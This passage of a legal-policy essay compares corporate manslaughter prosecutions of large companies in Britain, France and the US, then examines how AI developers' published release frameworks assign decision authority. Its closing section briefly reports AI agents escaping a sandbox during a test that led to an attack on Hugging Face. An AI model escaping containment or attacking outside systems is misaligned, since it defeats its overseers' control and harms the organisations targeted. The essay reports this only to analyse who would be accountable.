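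At least two large organizations have been charged with manslaughter since Roper's count, and neither was convicted of it. Kingsley Napley's *Health and Safety / Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) reports that in June 2025, after 24 days of deliberation, a jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of manslaughter over a patient's death but convicted it of a safety offence. In February 2026 prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against the industrial gas supplier Air Products on the third day of its trial over the deaths of two pest control workers, who suffocated at a chicken factory when leaking nitrogen displaced the oxygen in an alleyway.

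According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Companies fined over £2m after deaths of pest controllers at chicken factory*, Air Products pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £2,475,000, more than any company in the table paid for manslaughter. Including these two cases, courts have convicted one of eight known large defendants.

More cases are pending, and their charges are allegations unless a court convicts. Two contractors, Coleman and Company and Bluebell (Leeds), face manslaughter charges over the collapse of part of Didcot power station, which killed four workers in February 2016. Their first hearing is due in February 2027, according to Yakutina's *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*. O'Sullivan's *Mother was crushed to death by falling bricks* reported that the housebuilder Higgins Homes was on trial at the Old Bailey in October 2026 over bricks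 that fell on a passer-by. The same month, prosecutors charged a charity and a care home over two drownings, according to Civil Society's *Charity charged with corporate manslaughter over boat deaths* (2026).

The investigation into the Grenfell Tower fire in London may test the effect of diffusion more directly. Spencer reports that detectives were treating 19 companies or organizations and 58 individuals as suspects. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* cites lawyers who expect the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility to make criminal cases difficult. The difficulty would come from work being spread across many companies as well as within each one.

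### Roper's explanation

Roper attributes the shortage of cases mainly to enforcement, but first argues that the shortage is smaller than critics say. The government predicted 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, which it put at 3–4% of deaths at work. Deaths have since fallen to an average of 145 a year, so the same percentage would give four to six prosecutions a year, or 40 to 60 over a decade. The actual figure was 42. Holder, who campaigned for the Act, uses a much higher benchmark of about 45 prosecutions a year, which campaigners had expected after studying past workplace deaths.

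The number is low partly because prosecutors can bring an easier charge. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, they only have to prove that a company exposed people to an unreasonable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, wins about 92% of its cases. Roper argues that this gives the Crown Prosecution Service less reason to spend years on a manslaughter charge that may fail.

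The same alternative encourages plea bargains after charge. In three of the five failed cases against large defendants (JTF Wholesale, Terex GB and FP McCann), the company pleaded guilty to a safety offence and the court left the manslaughter charge "on file", neither trying it nor dismissing it. Without these cases, one of three large defendants was convicted, compared with 28 of 36 others. If size made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur about 16% of the time. This check is rough, because some cases against smaller companies may also have ended in bargains, but it shows how much the original result depends on these three.

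Large defendants also have an advantage because they can spend more on their defence. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust spent nearly £500,000 on an international law firm and a senior barrister to defend a manslaughter charge over a patient's death. The judge dismissed the charge because there was no case to answer. The average fine for corporate manslaughter was then just over £300,000, so a similar defence could have cost a small company more than the fine after a guilty plea. Some small companies in serious financial trouble didn't enter a plea.

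A failing company also has less to lose from a conviction. Roper checked the company register and found that 16 of the 29 convicted companies had gone into liquidation or been struck off. Some had stopped trading before sentencing. A large business that expects to keep trading has good reason to fight a manslaughter charge or bargain it down, even when there is clear evidence of who decided what.

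Police experience also varies by region. London has had several prosecutions while some other regions have had none, and Roper suspects that local investigators who have never handled such a case are less likely to build one. In Scotland, the government expected about two prosecutions a year, but there had been none by 2021, although workers there were more likely to be killed at work than those in England. In Northern Ireland, the government expected fewer than one prosecution a year, but there had been five convictions and three more cases that ended in safety convictions.

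The senior management test is the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland, so it can hardly explain the difference between them. That difference may come from prosecutors' attitudes or from a poor fit with Scots law, since the offence is based on an English one. This evidence explains why prosecutions are rare but not why convicted companies are small, because an inexperienced police force should miss cases against small companies as well as large ones. To explain the effect of size, Roper has to rely mainly on bargains and budgets.

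### The case against the senior management test

Many lawyers still attribute the small size of convicted companies to the senior management test. In the British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant?*, Simon Tingle of Pinsent Masons calls proof of senior management failure the biggest hurdle for prosecutors. He thinks almost all the convicted companies were small because prosecutors could find a senior manager close enough to the failure. Bevan Brittan's *Fines and prison sentences for health and safety manslaughter offences* (2022) likewise says that all the convicted companies were relatively small, "largely because" the offence requires a failing by senior management. That claim overlooks the conviction of CAV Aerospace, and Roper complains that commentators often make this mistake.

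A supporter of this view can also answer Roper's point about plea bargains. Prosecutors usually bargain because they think they might lose. If they doubt that they can prove senior management's role, a guilty plea to a safety offence looks attractive to them, and the company's lawyers know this. The test could then defeat a prosecution without any judge or jury applying it. It might also stop cases before charge, and those would not appear in Roper's list. Kingsley Napley (2020) blamed both the difficulty of attributing a gross breach to senior management in a company of any size and police who hand unfamiliar cases to the safety regulator.

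The Air Products case shows how hard it is to separate the role of the senior management test from that of the gross breach requirement. The prosecution told the sentencing judge that the company's culpability was high, but the judge put it at medium, according to *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026), a note from Crown Office Chambers, the barristers' chambers that defended the company. If the jury had taken the judge's view of the evidence, it might not have found a gross breach, whatever it thought about senior management. The jury in the North East London case gave no reasons, so its acquittal may also have had nothing to do with senior management.

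Tingle's article also contains an argument that supports Roper. In the three years after new sentencing guidelines took effect in 2016, courts imposed more than 70 fines over £1 million for offences covered by the guidelines. If a safety conviction costs a company about as much as a manslaughter conviction and is much easier to obtain, prosecutors have a reason to prefer it even when they could satisfy the senior management test.

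Both explanations are probably partly right. Roper concedes that prosecutions of large organizations usually fail, that the test could apply unequally to large and small ones, and that an offence based on management failure in general would have been better. Most convicted companies were small and 20 of the 29 pleaded guilty, so lawyers have learned little from the cases about how courts would apply the test to a complicated organization. An AI developer with billions of pounds in revenue would be far larger than CAV Aerospace, the only large company on Roper's list of convictions.

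### The base-rate problem

Of the convicted companies, 86% were small or very small, but this is weaker evidence than the gap in conviction rates. Most companies are small, so most convicted companies would be small even if the law treated every company alike. Measuring unequal treatment would require the number of deaths in companies of each size and how many of those deaths involved a failure bad enough to be manslaughter. Nobody has published those figures alongside Roper's.

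Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 145 deaths in an average year happen in small companies and 45 in larger ones. Suppose also that gross management failures cause 5% of the deaths in small companies but only 2% in larger ones, which can afford safety managers and training. Five deaths a year would then justify convicting a small company, and 0.9 would justify convicting a larger one. If prosecutors won every case, small companies would make up 85% of those convicted, almost exactly the real share, even though diffusion protected no one.

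If gross failures were instead equally common in small and large companies, small companies would account for only 69% of the cases deserving conviction, and their 86% share of actual convictions would look like serious bias.

The gap in conviction rates avoids part of this problem because it compares only companies that were charged, but prosecutors decide whom to charge. They might take a weak case against a large organization because the death attracted public attention, or charge a small company only when the evidence is overwhelming. Large defendants would then win more often because the cases against them were weaker. Or prosecutors might be so wary of large companies that they charge only the worst, and large companies would then be harder to prosecute than the conviction rates suggest. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need the files on deaths that never led to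 a charge.

### Federal convictions in the United States

Vicarious liability applies to crimes in American federal courts, so prosecutors do not need to find a guilty senior manager. If rules that focus on senior people were the main reason small companies dominate British convictions, small companies should be much less dominant in the American figures.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size* shows that 65.7% of the organizations sentenced in fiscal 2025 had fewer than 50 employees. The Commission put the proportion at 71.8% in fiscal 2024. Small companies can evidently make up a large majority of defendants even under the American rule, which makes attribution easy, so their majority in Britain is poor evidence that the senior management test protects large companies.

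Large organizations appear more often in the American data than in Roper's list. Of the 186 organizations whose size the Commission knew in 2024 and 2025, 27 (14.5%) had 1,000 or more employees. Roper's list has one large company among 29 (3.4%). The American share rose from 7.7% in 2024 (six organizations) to 19.4% in 2025 (21 organizations), which is a reason not to rely on a single year.

We would expect that difference if vicarious liability made large companies easier to convict, but the two sets of cases are very different. The British cases all involve deaths. The U.S. Sentencing Commission classed 37.3% of the American cases for 2025 as environmental crimes, 22.7% as fraud and 12.7% as money laundering. The American data also measure size by number of employees, while the British data use turnover. The base-rate problem applies here too. Companies with at least 1,000 employees are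 well under 1% of American businesses, so they are heavily overrepresented among convicted companies, but they also employ a large share of the workforce and have many more people who could commit a crime.

Senior people were often involved in the offence, even though the law did not require this for a conviction. Judges applied the Commission's formula for setting fines to 36 of the organizations sentenced in 2025. In 24 of those cases, the organization had at least ten employees and someone with substantial authority had taken part in the offence, condoned it or been wilfully ignorant of it. Three of the 24 involved an organization or unit with 5,000 or more employees. Size doesn't always keep people with authority out of the wrongdoing or prevent a court from finding out they were involved.

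The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* covers only convicted organizations and excludes those that made deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements. In these settlements, a company typically pays a penalty and promises to reform, and prosecutors agree to drop the charges later or never bring them. Large companies often use such agreements, so the Commission's data probably understate how often prosecutors have a strong case against one. Diffusion is a poor explanation for many of these missing convictions, because a company negotiating a settlement knows that one employee's crime could be enough to convict it.

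## What happened when large companies were prosecuted for deaths

Courts convict few large companies over deaths, but the number of convictions doesn't show why a particular prosecution failed. Inquiry reports, judgments and settlements are better evidence because they record who knew what. In six well-known cases, two English prosecutions failed, a French court convicted Air France and Airbus, BP and Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty, and Boeing made agreements that spared it a conviction. Diffusion clearly helped the company in only one case, an English prosecution involving a ferry. In at least two others, it mainly helped individuals.

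### Two English prosecutions that failed

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were shut but had left the car deck too early. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's practice was to assume they were shut unless someone reported a problem.

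People in the company already knew enough to prevent the disaster. The official inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen found that the company's ships had gone to sea with their doors open at least five times before. Management knew about some of these incidents but had not told the other captains. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed the idea. Sheen wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

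Prosecutors charged the operator and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to senior managers, with manslaughter. Mr Justice Turner first ruled that a company could be guilty of manslaughter, which had been in doubt. But he applied the identification doctrine, under which the company could be convicted only if someone senior enough to be identified with it was personally guilty, and he refused to let prosecutors combine several people's faults to establish the company's guilt. The prosecution also had to show that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a careful person in the defendant's position, and ferry captains testified that the risk had not occurred to them.

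In October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two. The company paid no fine. The case had taken about three and a half years.

Diffusion helped the company here in two ways. The better-known one is that the court refused to aggregate different people's faults. The second is that managers failed to tell captains about the earlier sailings. Captains who had heard about them might have found the danger obvious, so this failure may have helped produce the evidence that led to the acquittals. Under the 2007 Act, prosecutors could present the failure as part of how senior management organized the ships.

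The Maidstone case is a much weaker example of diffusion. Frances Cappuccini died in October 2012 after an emergency caesarean at a hospital run by Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust. She had lost a lot of blood, needed an operation and did not recover properly from the anaesthetic. Prosecutors charged one anaesthetist, Errol Cornish, with gross negligence manslaughter. A second anaesthetist had left the country. Prosecutors also charged the trust under the 2007 Act, alleging that it had employed anaesthetists it knew, or should have known, were not suitably qualified or trained.

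The senior management test applied, but the jury never had to consider it. In January 2016, a little over three years after the patient's death, Mr Justice Coulson ruled that neither Cornish nor the trust had a case to answer, so the trust paid no penalty. He thought Cornish's treatment of the patient was nowhere near gross negligence. The outcome did not depend on tracing a decision through the trust's management, and the same evidence would probably have failed against a small private clinic.

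### The French rule on organs and representatives

Under the French Penal Code, a company is criminally liable for offences that its "organs or representatives" commit on its behalf. Organs are the people and bodies that run the company, such as the chief executive and the board. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest court for criminal matters, it was argued that a representative is anyone with the power to bind the company in its dealings with others. An employee can also be a representative if a director has delegated powers to them, for example over safety at a factory. The rule covers people lower in the company than the identification doctrine does, but not every employee.

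French courts have been inconsistent about how precisely judges must identify the person at fault. Boeringer and Millerand describe a June 2006 ruling in which the Cour de cassation upheld a company's manslaughter conviction although the lower court had not said who was responsible for the failings. Five years later the Cour de cassation was stricter, holding that judges could not convict a company based on the conduct of two employees without explaining whether they actually had delegated powers and what their positions were (*Responsabilité pénale des personnes morales*, 2011).

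Legal scholars have debated the principle behind these rulings. Saint-Pau (2000), in *La responsabilité pénale des personnes morales est-elle une responsabilité par ricochet ?*, asked whether a company's liability is autonomous or derives from an individual's ("par ricochet"). Mayaud (2013), in *De la commission de l'infraction par les organes ou représentants*, examined the same question for deaths caused by negligence. A company gains little from spreading decisions across its staff if its guilt is autonomous, but if that guilt must derive from a particular director or delegate, a large French company has a weaker version of the English defence.

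A French court can convict an organization without convicting anyone in it. In 2008, an appeal court fined Nice's university hospital €20,000 for manslaughter. It said the trial judges had been wrong to require an individual's conviction first, according to the record of the hospital's further appeal to the Cour de cassation (2010).

The standard of fault is also lower for companies. Since 2000, a person who indirectly caused a death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed others to a particularly serious risk they must have known about, while a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence. The same poor decision by a safety director can therefore make the company guilty but not the director. In either case, the prosecution must prove that the fault certainly contributed to the death, which became the main issue in the flight AF447 case.

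### Flight AF447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the external sensors that measure airspeed. The pilots responded badly to the loss of reliable readings and put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

Air France's own pilots had already reported trouble with iced-up probes, and Airbus had similar reports from several airlines. In April 2023 a Paris court found that Airbus had been negligent in failing to combine these reports and recognize the wider pattern, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). It also found that Airbus should have had this type of probe replaced, and that Air France should have reminded its pilots about the earlier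 incidents. The court thus counted the failure to combine scattered information as a fault, whereas scattered information had helped the ferry company.

The court nevertheless acquitted both companies. Judge Sylvie Daunis said that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal offence. Better information might have improved the crew's chances, but the court could not be certain that it would have. Prosecutors had also concluded that the evidence did not establish guilt, though on appeal they asked for convictions and the maximum fine.

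On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and describes all six as indirect but certain contributions to the situation that made the deaths possible.

The court reached that certainty by asking what would have happened if the companies had acted properly. Airbus had classed the loss of speed readings as a "major" failure. The more serious "hazardous" rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. A message within the first few seconds explaining the fault, or a stall recovery procedure that Airbus had not yet introduced, would have let the crew respond correctly. Experts had said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The court also found that Airbus had been slow to inform airlines, and that Air France had trained its pilots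 inadequately and mishandled their safety reports. It rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

The two courts therefore agreed that the companies had been negligent but disagreed about causation. The appeal court's reasoning is strongest on the classification of the failure, because a more serious classification could have led regulators to ground the aircraft, which would have prevented the stall. It is less certain that better training would have changed what the three pilots did in the dark. An AI developer could raise the same doubt if a customer's mistake came between its own negligence and a death. The number of people outside the company who contributed to the death would then matter more than the number inside it.

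The appeal court's summary gives less prominence to attribution. It refers to Airbus and Air France as companies and mentions no director or delegate. The full judgment may identify them. If it does not, the stricter rulings on organs and representatives could give the companies a ground of appeal.

The conviction is not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Cour de cassation and pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. Air France also said it would appeal. According to Airways, the Cour de cassation will not re-examine the facts, but it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another retrial. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

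The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. Each fine was less than €1,000 per death, or a few minutes of the company's revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors charged no individual executives, which disappointed some of the Brazilian families.

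The case had lasted 17 years. Four months later, a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people and imposed the same fine, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. That case took 12 years. French courts can evidently convict companies in a complicated industry, but the cases take so long and the fines are so small that a conviction matters mostly for its effect on the companies' reputations.

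### Guilty pleas by BP and Pacific Gas and Electric

American prosecutors had an easier task because they could rely on vicarious liability. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 men. BP ran the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The presidential commission found that Transocean had a similar near miss in the North Sea four months earlier but did not pass the lessons on to the rig's crew.

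Prosecutors could charge BP without sorting out all of this by concentrating on its two supervisors on the rig, who had overseen a pressure test and allowed work to continue despite abnormal readings. BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, a federal offence that requires only ordinary negligence. It also pleaded guilty to two environmental offences and to obstructing Congress, and agreed to pay $4 billion. A judge accepted the plea in January 2013, less than three years after the explosion.

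No individual was convicted over the 11 deaths, although BP was. Prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter, but a federal appeal court held in 2015 that the offence of seaman's manslaughter did not cover them because they worked on the well rather than running the vessel. Prosecutors then dropped the remaining manslaughter charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, while a jury acquitted the other of the same offence.

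Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, is a better test of diffusion over time. On 8 November 2018 a worn metal hook on one of its transmission towers broke and dropped a live line, starting the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. The hook was almost a hundred years old, so several generations of employees had presumably helped decide when to inspect or replace such equipment. State investigators found that nobody had climbed the tower for a detailed inspection since at least 2001.

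In June 2020, 19 months after the fire, the chief executive pleaded guilty on the company's behalf to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The local district attorney did not charge any individuals, because investigators had not found enough evidence against any one person. Spreading decisions across many people protected the employees but did not protect the company, although the diffusion argument predicts that it would.

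Because the company pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how decades of small decisions could add up to criminal negligence by the company. It also had a practical reason to plead guilty, since it was in bankruptcy and had to complete its reorganization by the end of that month to use a state fund for future wildfire claims. The fine was about $3.5 million, the maximum, which was tiny compared with the $13.5 billion the company had separately agreed to pay fire victims.

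### Boeing and the missing message

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Engineers had expanded MCAS late in development so that it could activate at low speed as well as high speed. The group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change.

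The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) sets out the facts that Boeing accepted. Two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about the expanded scope of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff responsible for airworthiness about the expansion. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with manslaughter. Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' actions, and prosecutors were able to charge the company even though they alleged that only two employees had lied.

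It did help Boeing get better terms. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, an outsider who would check that the company was reforming, partly because, in their view, the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it. Other employees had also informed different FAA staff. BloombergQuint's *Were Boeing's Max Woes Really Not Pervasive?* expressed doubt that two employees could account for what had gone wrong. The reforms listed in the agreement also suggest a larger problem. Boeing had centralized safety work previously spread across the company and made all its engineers report through the chief engineer instead of the business units.

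Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, one of the technical pilots, with fraud, making him the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the crashes. A senior engineer testified that he had told Forkner about the low-speed change by phone, but there was no record of the call. Forkner's lawyers showed that the engineering department had kept sending his group a document that nobody had updated. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*.

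According to the defence, the engineers knew about the change but did not advise the FAA on training, and the man who did had not been told. This is very close to the textbook case of diffusion. The defence worked for him, but it is unclear whether it would have worked for Boeing, because no jury tried the company and Boeing had already signed a statement that the deception was deliberate.

### How agreements replace a trial

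Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement ran for three years. Prosecutors filed the charge at the start but postponed the case, whereas under a non-prosecution agreement they often file no charge. Boeing admitted the facts, agreed to cooperate and improve its compliance programme, and promised not to dispute those facts if prosecutors revived the case. If it kept its promises, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge.

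Britain also has deferred prosecution agreements, but only for listed economic crimes, and a judge must approve the terms. Manslaughter is not on the list, so a company could not settle a manslaughter charge there with a deal like Boeing's.

Boeing's 2021 agreement was worth just over $2.5 billion, but the criminal penalty was only $243.6 million. Another $1.77 billion was for airlines, from which Boeing could deduct what it had already paid them, and $500 million was for the families of the dead. The penalty equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding full simulator training for pilots, and it was the lowest amount in the sentencing guidelines' range. A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent because a company that thinks it has even a small chance of not being caught can expect to profit, leaving aside compensation and damage to its reputation.

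In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, which would have resulted in a conviction, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, according to the timeline in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025, prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

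Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant. According to the US Department of Justice's text of the deal, Boeing's anti-fraud controls had been inadequate at the time of the offence, but the company had since taken considerable steps to improve them.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, but he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe, FlightGlobal reported. Prosecutors had argued that a trial would be risky, but they had a confession signed by the chief executive and the chief legal officer, and O'Connor called their argument "unserious", according to The Texas Lawbook.

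Because of that confession, diffusion cannot explain why Boeing was not convicted. Prosecutors had failed to prove their case against Forkner, but Boeing had given up its right to contest the same facts. It avoided conviction because the government chose to drop the charge, which American judges have little power to prevent.

The families' court challenge shows how limited that power is. O'Connor found in 2023 that prosecutors had violated the families' legal right to be consulted before the first agreement. But he attributed the violation to legal error rather than bad faith, and left the agreement in place. A federal appeals court then ruled the families' challenge premature.

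When the families returned to court, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the second agreement, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had first called the challenge too early and then too late. In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

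People who defend such agreements can point to the size of the penalties and how quickly companies agree to them. Boeing's criminal penalty alone was far larger than the fines in the AF447 and Camp Fire cases, and the company agreed to it within two years of the second crash. A settlement can also require reforms, and if a conviction would cost the company its government contracts, settling spares employees and customers who did nothing wrong. A commentary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) called such an agreement "a significant win for the company" but also a compromise in which neither side wins or loses completely.

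The objection to such agreements is that the company and the prosecutors negotiate the account of what happened as well as the penalty. Nobody cross-examines the executives, and a finding that senior management was not involved may simply be what both sides could accept. In Boeing's case, the threat of prosecution also proved weak, since breaking one agreement led to another. It seems fair to call this financial accountability, because Boeing paid and admitted wrongdoing, but it was a poor way to find out who had decided what.

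### What the case reports can and cannot show

| Case | Rule of attribution | Company | Individuals | Criminal penalty for the company | Time from first death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | Identification doctrine | Acquitted | All seven cleared | None | 3.6 years |
| Maidstone NHS trust | Senior management test | No case to answer | One doctor cleared | None | 3.3 years |
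| Air France and Airbus | Organs or representatives | Convicted, appeals announced | None charged | €225,000 each | 17 years |
| BP | Vicarious liability | Pleaded guilty | Supervisors cleared of manslaughter | $4 billion | 2.8 years |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | Vicarious liability | Pleaded guilty | None charged | $3.5 million | 1.6 years |
| Boeing | Vicarious liability | Charge dismissed after agreements | One acquitted | $243.6 million, plus a further fine in 2025 | 7 years |

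The cases show that prosecutors can convict very large companies over deaths even when many people contributed. The quickest conviction came from a guilty plea in a country where the fault of ordinary employees is enough to convict the company. In the French convictions, the court found that each company had been negligent in how it handled warnings and training. No individual was convicted of manslaughter in any of the three convictions, so a company can be convicted even when prosecutors fail to find a guilty executive.

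We cannot estimate how often large companies are held to account from the three convictions in these six cases, because the cases are well known for the scale of the disaster or an unusual legal outcome. The sinking of a ferry or the loss of an airliner leads to a public inquiry, which is unusual after a single death in a large company's warehouse.

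## How AI developers' own documents describe who decides

Large AI developers publish accounts of how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so some of the information about who knew what is public before anything goes wrong. For the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the 737 MAX, it took inquiries and trials to establish this. According to the developers' accounts, very few people make the final decision on a release. It is harder to tell who decides to run a dangerous test, or which company in a corporate group is answerable for it.

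### Releasing a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

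Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger protections.

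Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), oversees major releases.

The advisory group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. Leadership appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. The framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster".

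This is similar to the imaginary release that led to the death in Leeds, and it has the same weakness. The group must give leadership its recommendation, its reasons and any relevant risks, but the framework does not require it to pass on the full test results, so a worrying result could be lost. But OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports the group received, its decision and its reasoning, so an investigator could compare what the group read with what it told the CEO.

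If a British court tried such a case, the written procedure would help the prosecution, because the framework gives OpenAI's CEO full authority to make the decision alone, which the Barclays executives did not have. A defence lawyer could point to the board's power to reverse the decision, but the CEO does not need the board's approval beforehand. If the CEO had designated someone else to decide, that person would almost certainly be a senior manager under the new UK rule.

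The framework dates from April 2025 and may not describe how OpenAI works now. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in California and the EU. The newer document refers readers back to the same procedure for release decisions. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

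A larger problem is that the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and the procedure mainly covers releases. It also applies to some agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, and it can apply to a model in development if the risk seems severe enough. But it does not name anyone who must approve a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. A lawyer could argue that the CEO's responsibility for "all final decisions" includes approving such a test, though this is much less clear than the CEO's responsibility for releases.

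In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a partial remedy. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This would extend the written record to an earlier stage, but OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case.

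### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead. They received the capability report itself. Before going ahead, they had to share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

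Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. Both companies have since revised their policies, so the table's comparison of three ways of organizing the decision may not match current practice.

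| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (October 2024) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluates** | Internal teams | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| **Who advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts | No separate adviser specified |
| **Who decides** | CEO or the CEO's designate | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body |
| **Who can override** | Board | Not specified, but board and trust hear first | Not specified |
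| **What is recorded** | Test and safeguard reports, the group's reasoning | Capability and safeguard reports, feedback | Safety case |

These differences would matter most under a rule that requires one guilty individual. A prosecutor would have to work out what each member of Google DeepMind's committee had read and how they had voted, but at Anthropic could start with the two office-holders who had received the report. A company that makes its lines of responsibility clear may therefore face more legal risk than one that does not. The differences should matter much less under the UK's 2007 Act, which does not require one guilty individual.

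### Few decision-makers and a long paper trail

By some measures, AI developers are much less diffuse than the companies in the previous cases. OpenAI employs thousands of people, while JPMorgan Chase employs more than 300,000. An airline's safety depends on what pilots and mechanics do at many airports every day, whereas a few people at an AI developer's headquarters decide whether to release a major model, and their decision affects every customer.

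Those people can also stop projects. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, Axios reported. It also paused many research projects involving Astra, a powerful model it had not yet released, until they could meet a tougher security standard. After a future accident, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody had the power to stop a dangerous project.

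Written thresholds also make it harder for developers to deny that they knew about a risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework warned that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox 15 months later. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If Astra later causes harm of that kind, OpenAI's executives cannot plausibly say that only the engineers knew what it could do.

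After *R v Rose*, general knowledge of a danger may not be enough to convict anyone. A published warning about sandboxes does not prove that a particular executive knew in June that a particular sandbox was leaking. Emails and internal alerts would be better evidence of what the executive knew.

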